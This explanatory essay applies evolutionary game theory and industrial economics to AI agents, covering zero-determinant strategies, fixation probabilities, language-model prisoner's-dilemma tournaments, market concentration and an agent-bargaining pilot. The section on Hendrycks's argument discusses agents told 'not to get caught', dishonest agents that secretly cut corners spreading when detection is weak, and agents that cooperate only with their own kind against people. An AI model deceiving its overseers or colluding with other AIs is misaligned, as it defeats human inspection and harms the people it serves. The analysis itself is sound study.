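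A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. Suppose nearly everyone plays strategy I and a few play J. Almost all matches are then against I, so J cannot spread if it earns less against I than I earns against itself. If they earn the same, the rare matches against J make the difference, and J cannot spread if it earns less against itself than I earns against J. Tit for tat earns 30 against itself, while permanent defection earns only 14 against it. Permanent defection earns 10 against itself, while tit for tat earns 9 against it. Each is therefore stable against the other. The winner of a match is the player who scores higher in it, but neither test compares those two scores.

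### A strategy that wins its matches and dies out

Adami and Hintze (2013), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, applied these tests to the strategies that Press and Dyson had discovered a year earlier. Their main example is a zero-determinant player that holds every opponent to an average of 2 points per round. They matched it with win-stay, lose-shift, which recovers well from errors:

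| | Against zero-determinant | Against win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero-determinant earns** | 2 | 2.455 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift earns** | 2 | 3 |

(The exact value of 2.455 is 27/11, which the paper misprints in one place as 11/27.)

The zero-determinant player wins every match between the two types, by 2.455 to 2. But zero-determinant players earn only 2 from one another, while win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 from one another. If the zero-determinant share is x, its players average 2x + 2.455(1 − x) and the others average 2x + 3(1 − x). The second average is higher whenever both types are present, so win-stay, lose-shift drives the zero-determinant players extinct from any starting mix.

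The zero-determinant share falls slowly at first, because win-stay, lose-shift players benefit only when they meet each other. Under the replicator equation, falling from 90% to 50% takes more than three times as long as falling from 50% to 10%.

Adami and Hintze also simulated 1,024 agents that each played against eight others chosen at random. At every step, they replaced about one agent with a copy of another, favouring high scorers for copying. They started with zero-determinant agents as either 40% or 60% of the population and averaged 40 runs. The results followed the replicator equation closely, even though the equation's payoffs assume endless matches and the agents played only about 500 rounds against each opponent.

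The zero-determinant player does take over some populations. Since it gives both types 2 points, its fate depends on whether it earns more from its rivals than they earn from each other:

| Rival | Zero-determinant earns from it | It earns from its own kind | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.67 | 3.00 | Zero-determinant |
| A generous cooperator | 2.125 | 2.11 | Zero-determinant |
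| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.455 | 3.00 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| Always defect | 0.75 | 1.00 | Always defect |

The generous cooperator in the second row is the strategy that evolved in the team's earlier simulations. It often cooperates even after both players have defected. The zero-determinant player has a slight advantage over it when nothing mutates. But when Adami and Hintze gave each of the zero-determinant strategy's probabilities a 1% chance of mutating, the strategy turned into something like this cooperator after about 500 generations. A slightly altered copy of a zero-determinant strategy is usually no longer zero-determinant, so it can't control its opponent's score.

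Extortionate strategies, which force an unequal split, do even worse against each other. Two extorters end up defecting and get 1 point each. An opponent that gives in to an extorter gets more than 1, so a few such opponents can always invade a population of extorters.

### Players that recognise their own kind

The zero-determinant player's problem disappears if it can cooperate with its own copies and use its usual strategy only on strangers. Adami and Hintze gave it a tag for this purpose and matched it with permanent defectors. Two tagged players now get 3 each. When a tagged player meets a defector, it gets 0.75 and the defector gets 2, and two defectors get 1 each. With a tagged share of x, the tagged players earn more if

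3x + 0.75(1 − x) > 2x + 1(1 − x)

This simplifies to x > 0.25(1 − x), or x > 0.2, so tagged players displace the defectors once they exceed 20% of the population.

Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be short-lived, because the players it harms can evolve too. They might copy the tag and collect the cooperation meant for insiders. Or they might learn to recognise each other, so that they each get 3 instead of 1 when they meet. The tagged players then need x > 2.25(1 − x), which is a share of over 69%. AI agents might keep such an advantage longer if they identified one another by cryptographic signatures, which outsiders can't easily forge, but their rivals could use signatures too.

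The 20% threshold exists because the zero-determinant strategy loses to defectors. If the tagged players defected against strangers instead, they would get 1 from each defector, the same as defectors get from each other, and 3 from each fellow tagged player. They would then outscore the defectors however small their share of the population.

Lee, Harper and Fryer (2014), in *The Art of War*, built players that recognise their own kind without tags. Each player chooses its first ten moves against a new opponent to learn as much as possible about the opponent's strategy. Players of the same type choose their moves by the same rule, so an unexpected move suggests that the opponent is a stranger. Even when 5% of moves were errors, the players identified 98% of the strangers that were hardest to detect within ten rounds, though they mistook 10% of their own kind for strangers.

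Lee and colleagues put one of these players into a population of 100. It took over the population about 44% of the time when the others played tit for tat, 5.5% when they always defected and 2% when they played win-stay, lose-shift. A newcomer with no advantage would succeed 1% of the time. None of the six strategies they tested displaced a population of these players in at least 10,000 simulations each.

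### How chance can stop a better agent

Those low success rates show that a better type can fail through bad luck. The replicator equation leaves this out because it describes a population so large that chance averages out. The Moran process is the usual model for smaller populations. At each step, an agent chosen with probability proportional to its fitness makes a copy, and the copy replaces an agent chosen at random.

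Suppose one newcomer with relative fitness r enters a population of N. Whenever the number of newcomers changes, it is r times as likely to go up as down. It follows that the quantity (1/r)^i, where i is the number of newcomers, stays the same on average from step to step. It starts at 1/r and ends at 1 if the newcomers die out or at 1/r^N if they take over. If ρ is the probability that they take over, then 1/r = (1 − ρ) + ρ/r^N, which gives

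ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

This is the fixation probability. For a newcomer with a 10% advantage in a population of 100, it is about 9%:

| Newcomer's fitness | One newcomer takes over | Ten newcomers take over |
|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 1 in 340,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Equal | 1% | 10% |
| 1% higher | 1.6% | 15% |
| 10% higher | 9% | 61% |
| Twice as high | 50% | 99.9% |

The risk is greatest at the start, when a few unlucky replacements can eliminate every copy.

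Each newcomer with a 10% advantage has a 9% chance of taking over, even if earlier ones like it failed. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 53% after eight arrivals and 91% after 25. An improvement that many developers could find independently will probably spread eventually, though luck largely determines whose version does. If only one developer ever finds it and starts with a single copy, it could easily disappear. But a developer can usually launch many copies of a program at once, and 50 copies with a 10% advantage in a population of 100 agents have a 99% chance of taking over.

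### When one type remains and when several coexist

According to the competitive exclusion principle, two types that depend on exactly the same limited resource can't coexist indefinitely if one is even slightly better at using it. If one type has a steady 1% advantage, the ratio of its numbers to the other's grows by 1% each generation, so it takes about 920 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%. That would take 77 years if people replaced their agents every month, or 38 days if programs copied themselves every hour.

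Different types of agent can coexist if they rely on different resources or occupy separate niches. Suppose one agent is best at writing software and another at checking contracts. If customers choose an agent for each task separately, both survive. But if each customer must pick one agent for both tasks, the agents compete for the same customers, and the more useful one overall can displace the other.

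Types can also coexist in a single niche if each one's advantage fades as it becomes common. In Chicken, going straight works well against drivers who swerve and badly against drivers who don't. If a share x of the population always goes straight and the rest always swerve, then with the ranks from 1 to 4 as payoffs, a driver who goes straight averages x + 4(1 − x) and one who swerves averages 2x + 3(1 − x). These are equal when x is 1/2, so the population settles at half of each type. If a crash scores −100 instead of 1, it settles with only 1 driver in 103 going straight. A trading method that exploits a pattern in prices may behave similarly, since the profit shrinks as more agents trade on that pattern.

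For two types, the replicator equation therefore has three main outcomes:

| Which type earns more | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same one at every mix | It takes over | Win-stay, lose-shift against zero-determinant |
| Whichever is common enough | The starting mix decides | Tit for tat against permanent defection |
| Whichever is rarer than at the balance point | Both remain | Reckless and cautious drivers in Chicken |

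With three or more types, they may also keep replacing one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

In a finite population with no new arrivals, chance eventually eliminates all types but one, even in the third case, though this can take an extremely long time. If a type is a program, its extinction need not be permanent, because anyone who kept a copy can start it again.

### Does natural selection favour selfish AIs?

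Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection will probably fill the world with selfish AI agents, meaning agents that spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. He expects AI agents to meet these conditions because companies will customise them for different uses, build new versions from old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

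In one of his examples, some companies instruct their agents never to break the law, while others instruct theirs not to get caught. The second group has more options and so tends to do better. Careful developers can't prevent this by building safe agents themselves, because less careful ones will build agents that outcompete them. His argument doesn't need a single dominant agent, since a trait could take over by spreading across thousands of separate agents.

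The main objection is that selection favours whatever the selector rewards. Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that dogs also meet Hendrycks's three conditions, yet breeders have made many of them meek and obedient by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. They argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild. People still decide which AI systems to train, release and withdraw. Engineers also borrow improvements from unrelated systems and redesign whole systems at once, which makes AI development less like biological evolution.

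Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI systems can be dangerous, since an army could breed them to be lethal. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be a grave danger.

Breeding works only on traits that the breeder can detect. Hendrycks notes that an agent may spread only because it appears useful, and deception is harder to detect than aggression in a dog. Suppose an agent that secretly cuts corners is copied 10% more often than an honest one, but its owners stop using it if they catch it. If they catch a fraction q of such agents in each generation, the ratio of dishonest to honest agents is multiplied by 1.1 × (1 − q) each time. The dishonest type therefore spreads if q is below 1/11, or about 9%. Whether people can domesticate AI depends heavily on how well they can inspect it.

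The mathematics of repeated games also weakens the argument that selection leads to selfishness, because types that exploit their own kind tend to die out. This offers people little reassurance, because a population of agents that cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else, including people, is evolutionarily stable.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels returned to the question in 2026. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* outlines their distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Steels and his co-authors want humans to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. They add that AI could evolve faster than organisms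 because it can pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry welcomes the distinction but thinks the ecosystem scenario is further away than they suggest.

### Evolutionary tournaments with language models

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments in which language models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Six of them began with two copies each of ten standard strategies and two language models, one from Google and one from OpenAI. After every round, a match ended with a fixed probability that the models knew in advance. The agents all played one another, and then types that had scored above average gained copies at the expense of the rest. The table shows the population after five such phases:

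| Models | Chance of ending after each round | Google's copies | OpenAI's copies | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 2 | 2 | Win-stay, lose-shift (6) |
| Older | 25% | 2 | 2 | Tit for tat (3) |
| Newer | 10% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian (7) |
| Newer | 25% | 2 | 2 | None; no type gained or lost a copy |
| Newer, random player re-added each phase | 10% | 3 | 2 | Bayesian and generous tit for tat (4 each) |
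| Newer | 75% | 16 | 0 | Google's Gemini (16) |

The Bayesian program guesses which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply.

Game length mattered most. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, matches averaged 1.3 rounds, which left little time to reward or punish opponents. Gemini cooperated 2% of the time in this tournament, down from 77% in the one with a 25% chance of ending after each round. It took over two-thirds of the population, and the rest went to a version of tit for tat that starts by defecting. OpenAI's model raised its cooperation rate to 96% and had disappeared by the third phase.

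In the seventh tournament, the newer Google and OpenAI models played against Anthropic's Claude, the Bayesian program and a random player. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round. All three models cooperated over 92% of the time. Google's Gemini and the Bayesian program each grew from four copies to six, and Claude grew from four to five, while OpenAI's model fell from four to three.

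The rules may partly explain the stability at 25%. They multiply each type's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, then round the result. A type with two copies that scores 10% above the average gets 2 × 1.21 = 2.42, which rounds to 2. It needs to score about 12% above the average to gain a copy. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once and used small models, so differences of one or two copies mean little.

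Language models adjust to a known end too. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) told models that they would play exactly ten rounds, and the models moved towards defection near the end. A player using backward induction would defect from the first round.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four newer models write complete strategies in advance. Two were Google's (Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the others were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three styles of prompt. Populations of twelve agents, each with one of these attitudes, then went through a Moran process until only one attitude was left. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated this 500 times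 for each condition, with matches of 1,000 rounds. These are the averages over the twelve combinations of model and prompt, with the range in brackets:

| Aggressive agents at the start | Aggressive takeovers if only luck mattered | Without errors | With 10% of moves flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 13% (2–27%) | 29% (14–40%) |
| 8 of 12 | 67% | 42% (12–65%) | 65% (52–77%) |

Without errors, aggressive agents took over less often than luck alone would predict, because they scored poorly against each other, not because they lost matches. With the standard prompt, Claude's aggressive and cooperative strategies both scored about 1.89 per round when they met. But aggressive strategies scored only 1.00 against each other, while cooperative ones scored 2.98.

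With errors, the results were on average close to chance. Selection barely favoured either aggressive or cooperative strategies, so whichever began in the majority usually took over. Error rates could therefore matter more than the choice of model, although the models did differ. In the harshest condition, aggressive strategies took over most often with Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 77%.

Asking the models to criticise and rewrite their own strategies also helped the aggressive strategies. From an equal start without errors, Claude's aggressive strategies then took over the population 23% of the time instead of 2%. They earned 2.43 from each other instead of 1.00, which is possible only if they cooperated much more. The strategies that did better were therefore less aggressive, although they were still labelled aggressive.

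Results from other experiments are less consistent. Zúñiga Bolívar cites a study of hundreds of agents, by the team whose method he used, in which newer models made outcomes worse for the group. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied the replicator equation to three types of language-model agents that wrote programs that could read each other's code. In a coin-collecting game, one type increased its share of the population from nearly every starting mix.

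*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares selection in a finite population with the behaviour of language models when every payoff is multiplied by the same factor. In the evolutionary model, larger payoffs strengthen selection, and players that always defect increasingly take over, but the language models became more cooperative. These results don't contradict each other, because the evolutionary model describes which strategies would survive repeated copying, while the experiment shows how fixed models play. A cooperative model could still become less common if people copied whichever agents earned most.

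## Concentration in markets for AI

Customers do much of the selecting among commercial agents. A developer runs more copies of an agent when more people pay for it, and retires it when customers leave. Economists have found several ways this can leave a market with very few sellers, even if no seller attacks a rival.

### Large fixed costs

Training a model costs a great deal up front, while serving each customer afterwards costs relatively little. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and lasts a year, and each customer pays $100 a year and costs $20 to serve. A seller then needs 12.5 million customers to break even, so a market of 50 million customers can support at most four sellers of equal size. The average cost per customer also falls as a seller grows, from $120 with 10 million customers to $45 with 40 million.

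If the cost of training triples and the market doesn't grow, a seller needs 37.5 million customers, and there is room for only one seller. If the number of customers also triples, there is room for four again. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, think it unclear whether costs or demand will grow faster. They cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models has roughly tripled each year. A single model can write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so its developer can spread the cost of training over many industries.

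Price competition can drive sellers out even when the market has room for them. If customers see no difference between the products, each seller gains by slightly undercutting the others until the price reaches $20, and nobody recovers the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this in late 2024, with prices barely covering the cost of running the models. Many digital platforms went through a similar period of losses before a few survivors earned monopoly profits.

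A seller can take the whole market only if it can serve everyone. In a market of 50 million customers, if the leader has enough chips for 20 million, the other 30 million have to go elsewhere. This limit protects rivals more in AI than in ordinary software, because every answer uses computing power.

### Lock-in

A product has increasing returns to adoption if it becomes more valuable to new customers as more people use it. This can happen because of a network effect, as with telephones, or because the makers improve the product as they gain experience. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) showed how chance can then determine which competing product wins.

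Suppose half of all customers prefer agent A and half prefer agent B. A customer values the preferred agent at 15 and the other at 10, and each earlier customer of an agent adds 2 to its value. Customers arrive in random order, and each makes one permanent choice. Someone who prefers B will still choose A if A is at least three customers ahead, because 3 × 2 is more than the difference of 5. Here is one possible sequence:

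| Customer | Prefers | Chooses | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | A | 2 |
| 5 | B | B | 1 |
| 6 | A | A | 2 |
| 7 | A | A | 3 |
| 8 | B | A | 4 |

When the eighth customer arrives, A has five customers and B has two. This customer would get 10 + 5 × 2 = 20 from A and 15 + 2 × 2 = 19 from B, so they choose A. Every later customer also chooses A. If we swap the two types of customer, we get an equally likely sequence in which B wins. On average, one agent gets three ahead after only nine customers. An observer who knows everything except the order of arrival can predict that one agent will take over, but not which one.

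A more attractive agent is more likely to lock in the market. If customers who prefer B value it only 3 points more than A, A needs a lead of two to lock in the market, while B still needs a lead of three. A then wins 60% of the time.

The winning product can also be worse than the losing one would have been. Suppose everyone values A at 10 plus 1 for each earlier customer of A, and B at 8 plus 2 for each earlier customer of B. The first customer chooses A, and so do all the others. The eleventh gets 20 from A, but would have got 28 from B if the first ten had chosen B. By then, a subsidy for B would have to exceed 12 to win that customer, and the amount needed would grow with every further sale of A. Arthur suggests that petrol cars may have beaten steam cars in this way, after one or two petrol designs gained a temporary lead in the late 1890s.

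Strong differences in taste delay lock-in. If customers value their preferred agent 50 points more than the other, one agent has to get 26 customers ahead before the market locks in, which takes 676 customers on average. Arthur notes that both products can survive if the benefit of extra customers eventually runs out. If extra customers make a product worse, for example by slowing it down, the two products split the market evenly.

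Easy switching is only a partial remedy for market concentration. It frees customers who would otherwise stay with a product out of habit, but those who value a large network will still choose the biggest one. Common standards are a better remedy for network effects because they let customers of one product deal with customers of another.

Korinek and Vipra consider network effects much weaker for AI models than for digital platforms, since a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins. Developers can train new models on data from their users, but Korinek and Vipra say this isn't the main source of improvement. If the benefit of extra data shrinks quickly enough as a developer collects more, smaller rivals may even gain more from each new customer. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) argues that the feedback between usage and model quality has grown stronger as developers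 rely more on human ratings and computer-generated data, and that it could push the industry towards a natural monopoly, where one seller can serve everyone most cheaply. This theoretical result depends on how much new data improves a model and how quickly old data loses its value. The paper's proposed remedy is to make developers share data, but Korinek and Vipra warn that this can conflict with privacy law.

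### Superstars

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why a slightly better performer can earn far more than the next best. A singer in a concert hall reaches one audience a night, but a recording can reach everyone, so few people need to settle for the second-best singer. An AI model can reach everyone in the same way.

Suppose 10 million customers each need a contract checked. Agent A's work is worth $100 to each customer and agent B's is worth $99, and both agents cost $20 per contract to run. If B charges $20, each customer gains $79. A can charge almost $21 and still leave customers slightly better off, so A gets every customer and makes nearly $10 million, while B makes nothing. But A earns less than $1 per contract, because B would win the customers if A charged more. An agent can therefore take over a market without being able to charge much more than its rivals.

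Small differences in quality are worth more when the stakes are higher. An agent that raises the chance of winning a $1 billion lawsuit by one percentage point is worth an extra $10 million to its client.

If A can check only 4 million contracts, B gets the other 6 million. B also keeps some customers if customers disagree about which agent is better. Korinek and Vipra use scores from the LMSYS leaderboard, where users compare two models' answers to the same request. In November 2024 OpenAI's best model was 37 points ahead of Google's, so users would prefer the OpenAI model's answer about 55% of the time. If users could always pick the answer they preferred, Google's model would still win about 45% of requests.

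Subscriptions can turn this small difference into a large one. If each user tried both models on 101 requests and subscribed to whichever won more often, about 86% would choose OpenAI's. This assumes the odds are the same for every user and request. Korinek and Vipra suggest aggregators that give access to several models for one fee, so that customers don't have to choose just one.

### Spending races on quality

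In the example with fixed training costs, a market with three times as many customers had room for three times as many sellers. The economist John Sutton argued that this does not hold in industries where sellers can attract customers by spending more on quality. A bigger market makes spending on quality more profitable, so sellers spend more, and there is no more room for newcomers than before.

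We can show this with the contest function, using each seller's research spending as its strength and its probability of winning as its share of revenue. With *n* equal sellers and total revenue R, each spends *m*(*n* − 1)R/*n*² in equilibrium, where *m* measures how strongly customers respond to spending. Here are the results for *m* = 1.5 and a market worth $12 billion:

| Sellers | Revenue of each | Spending of each | Profit of each |
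|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6 billion | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 3 | $4 billion | $4 billion | 0 |
| 4 | $3 billion | $3.4 billion | −$0.4 billion |

The market has room for three sellers. If it grows to $120 billion, every number in the last three columns becomes ten times larger, but there is still room for only three. In general, if *m* is above 1, the number of sellers can't exceed *m*/(*m* − 1). That allows five if *m* is 1.25 and eleven if it is 1.1. If *m* is 1 or less, this kind of spending doesn't limit the number of sellers.

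Imitation reduces *m*, because a seller gains few customers from an improvement that its rivals can soon copy. According to Korinek and Vipra, GPT-4 had a significant technological lead in September 2023. A little over a year later, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. One of them, xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra conclude that anyone willing to spend enough can enter the market. This is compatible with Sutton's argument, because the leaders can change while the cost of joining them keeps their number small.

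Imitation would be less effective if the best AI model greatly sped up work on its successor, as in the growth models discussed earlier. Korinek and Vipra suggest making developers share research results in that case, though they note that this could make AI less safe.

### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all sellers' percentage market shares. If four sellers have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal sellers score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal sellers that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 for the four-seller market.

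American competition authorities regard a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. If the two smallest sellers in the example merged, the index would rise from 3,000 to 3,400. A large company can avoid merger review by absorbing a smaller one without buying it. In March 2024, for instance, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection as part of a $650 million licensing deal.

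The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market shares at one point in time, so it is 5,200 whether one seller permanently has 60% of a market and its rival 40%, or the two swap places every year. A high value may also mean only that customers prefer an efficient seller.

### How shares have moved since 2023

According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI received 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. These shares put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared percentage shares, at 2,470 or more. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, so 69% of spending went to services based on the GPT-4 series. If we count OpenAI and Microsoft as one seller, the index is at least 4,810.

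Figures from July 2026 are very different. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses data from OpenRouter, which passes requests to models from many developers. The largest provider had 19% of usage, and every other provider had less than 16%. The index was about 1,150, roughly what nine equal sellers would produce.

The fall from 4,810 to 1,150 probably exaggerates the change. People who use OpenRouter have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and its data leave out everyone who uses a developer's own app. The earlier figures also measure spending, while OpenRouter's measure usage. Akimitsu reports that Chinese developers had about 66% of OpenRouter usage in July 2026 and American developers had 33%. If the Chinese models cost a tenth as much per unit of use, their developers would receive 17% of the revenue.

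Customers also seem to switch providers more slowly than rival models improve. Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI still had a significant lead in users and revenue in November 2024, when rival models were nearly as good. The evidence suggests that no developer has pulled far ahead in usage, but the evidence on how revenue is divided is much weaker.

Counting models instead of customers gives an even lower index, about 490 for developers of frontier models in 2025. This count gives every model equal weight, regardless of how many people use it. The index is higher when developers are grouped by country, and it rose from about 2,980 in 2023 to about 5,540 in 2026 (a provisional figure based on only 23 models). In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models counted and American ones released 68. Many companies can therefore compete even when two countries produce most of the models.

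### Chips, models and agents

The supplies that developers depend on are much more concentrated than the models themselves. Akimitsu compares them on the same index:

| Product or service | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | about 57% | 4,174 |
| AI accelerator chips | 86% | at least 7,400 |
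| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

(The figure for accelerators is the square of the largest share, since Akimitsu gives no index for them.)

A monopoly supplier of a minor component can do more harm by refusing to sell it than by raising its price. If a material makes up 1% of a chip's cost and its price triples, the chip costs only 2% more. But if the supplier refuses to sell, nobody can make the chip. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, and banned exports of it to the United States in 2024. A supplier with this much control could stop a rival from growing without attacking its computers. Whether that disables the rival permanently depends on how soon another supplier can produce the material.

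Agents add another layer, because many of them can run on one model. Suppose ten companies each sell a trading agent with 10% of the market. The index for agents is then 1,000. If seven of the agents run on one developer's model and three on another's, the index for models is 5,800. If one company makes all the chips, the index for chips is 10,000.

We can't tell who is winning from any one of these numbers. The ten companies may earn different profits even though seven of them use the same model. But the developer of that model could raise its price for all seven, withdraw it, or sell its own trading agent on better terms. Korinek and Vipra point out that OpenAI gave some companies early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors. They suggest rules like those for electricity companies, which must charge similar customers the same price for the same service.

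### Would powerful agents trade with weak ones?

If a few agents take over the markets in which they compete, the rest might still earn a living by selling the winners something else. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which the most powerful agents instead trade only among themselves.

A fixed amount of money circulates among the agents. In each round, every agent spends all its money, dividing it between its own production and other sellers in the same proportions every time. Money it spends on its own production stays with it. Each buyer gets a fixed benefit per dollar from each seller and cares only about its average benefit per round over the very long run.

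Take two agents, A and B. A spends a fraction *p* of its money on B's products, and B spends a fraction *q* of its money on A's. In the long run, A holds *q*/(*p* + *q*) of all the money. If A gets a benefit of *a* per dollar from its own production and *b* from B's, its average benefit is

*q*/(*p* + *q*) × [*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*]

Suppose B spends everything on A's products (*q* = 1). If A buys nothing from B, A ends up with all the money and gets *a*. If A spends everything on B's products, A holds half the money on average and gets *b*/2. So even in the most favourable case, A buys from B only if *b* is at least twice *a*. The same is true for B, and Cai and colleagues prove that no equilibrium includes trade unless both agents can at least double their benefit per dollar.

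Even then, they may not trade. Suppose each agent gets 10 per dollar from its own production and 30 from the other's, and each starts with half of one dollar. Cai and colleagues' formulas give three equilibria:

| Share of money each spends on the other | Average benefit to each |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Half | 10 |
| All | 15 |

If neither agent is buying, one that starts to buy alone will lose all its money, so both can stay stuck in the worst of the three outcomes.

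With more agents, an agent can do better by buying from a good customer than from a good producer. In a three-agent example, one seller offers the first agent 9.8 per dollar but spends only 1% of its own money on that agent's products. The other seller offers 1 per dollar but spends 50% of its money on them. The first agent does slightly better by spending all its money with the second seller.

The result about powerful agents concerns two strong agents and two weak ones, where every buyer gets more per dollar from either strong agent than from either weak one. A strong agent never buys from a weak one, because it gets more by keeping the money and using its own production. Any money a weak agent spent on a strong one would therefore never come back. If it spent 1% of its money this way each round, it would have 37% left after 100 rounds and almost nothing after 1,000. Since only the long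 run counts, the weak agents don't buy from the strong ones either.

This seems to contradict comparative advantage, the standard economic argument that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a strong agent can write 10 programs or check 10 contracts in an hour, and a weak agent can write 1 program or check 5 contracts. The strong agent gives up one program for each contract it checks, while the weak agent gives up only a fifth of a program. If the strong agent writes one program for every two contracts the weak agent checks, the weak agent can check five contracts in an hour and receive 2.5 programs, instead of writing one itself. The strong agent spends a quarter of an hour writing those programs, instead of half an hour checking the contracts.

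The two arguments differ mainly because Cai and colleagues fix the benefit per dollar. In an ordinary market, a weak agent that nobody hires can lower its price. If it offers 1 unit of benefit per dollar and a strong agent can produce 2 units per dollar itself, the weak agent can cut its price by 60% and offer 2.5. The strong agent then has a reason to buy, and some of the money it receives from weak agents goes back to them.

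The assumption that agents care only about the distant future has a smaller effect. Suppose a weak agent gets ten times as much per dollar from a strong agent as from its own production. If the weak agent values each round less than 90% as much as the one before, it does better to spend all its money on the strong agent immediately. But if benefits per dollar are still fixed, the strong agent would never buy anything in return, so trade would stop when the weak agent ran out of money.

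So the theorem gives little reason to expect powerful agents to trade only with each other. But comparative advantage also protects weak agents less than it seems to. In the example, the weak agent earns 2.5 programs per hour. If a copy of the strong agent could write 10 per hour on the same chip, the chip's owner gains by replacing the weak agent. A weak agent would be safer on hardware that can't run the strong one, but it would still have to earn enough to pay for its electricity.

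## Experiments in which AI agents bargained and traded

In theory, a slightly better agent could take a whole market or earn barely more than its rivals. Researchers have begun to run experiments in which language models haggle with one another, sometimes over real goods. Most of these experiments measure prices and points, so they are better evidence about winning a single negotiation than about taking over a market.

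### What a better model earned

In December 2025, Anthropic set up a classified-ads market in which its Claude models did all the buying and selling for 69 of its employees (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

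Anthropic also ran three versions of the market with the same people, but nobody carried out the deals from those three. In two of the four markets, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare the same item's price when different agents traded it.

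Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item than Haiku sellers, on average, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so each difference comes to about an eighth of the mean price. Anthropic's estimate treats the two effects as additive, which gives these prices relative to a deal between two Haiku agents:

| | Haiku buys | Opus buys |
|---|---|---|
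| **Haiku sells** | 0 | −$2.45 |
| **Opus sells** | +$2.68 | +$0.23 |

An item costs $5.13 more when Opus sells it to Haiku than when Haiku sells it to Opus. But when both agents are Opus, the price is almost the same as when both are Haiku. A better model therefore gets its owner a better price only when the other side uses a worse model.

The price gap can be much larger in single cases. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That gap is more than twice the table's same-item estimate of $2.45, probably because the two averages cover different items, so the same-item estimate is the better guide.

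People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. The average participant made between five and six deals per market, so this advantage was proportionally larger than the one in prices. Someone who made three sales and three purchases would have been about $15 better off with Opus, not counting any extra deals.

Anthropic calls this a pilot, with volunteers who all worked for the same company. It also warns that the price estimates may be too high. The agents chose which deals to pursue, so Opus may have been better at spotting good deals as well as at haggling.

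Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports a smaller advantage. In retail price negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than when both agents were equally capable. The advantage may be smaller because shops publish list prices, which leave less room for bargaining than there is in the sale of a second-hand snowboard.

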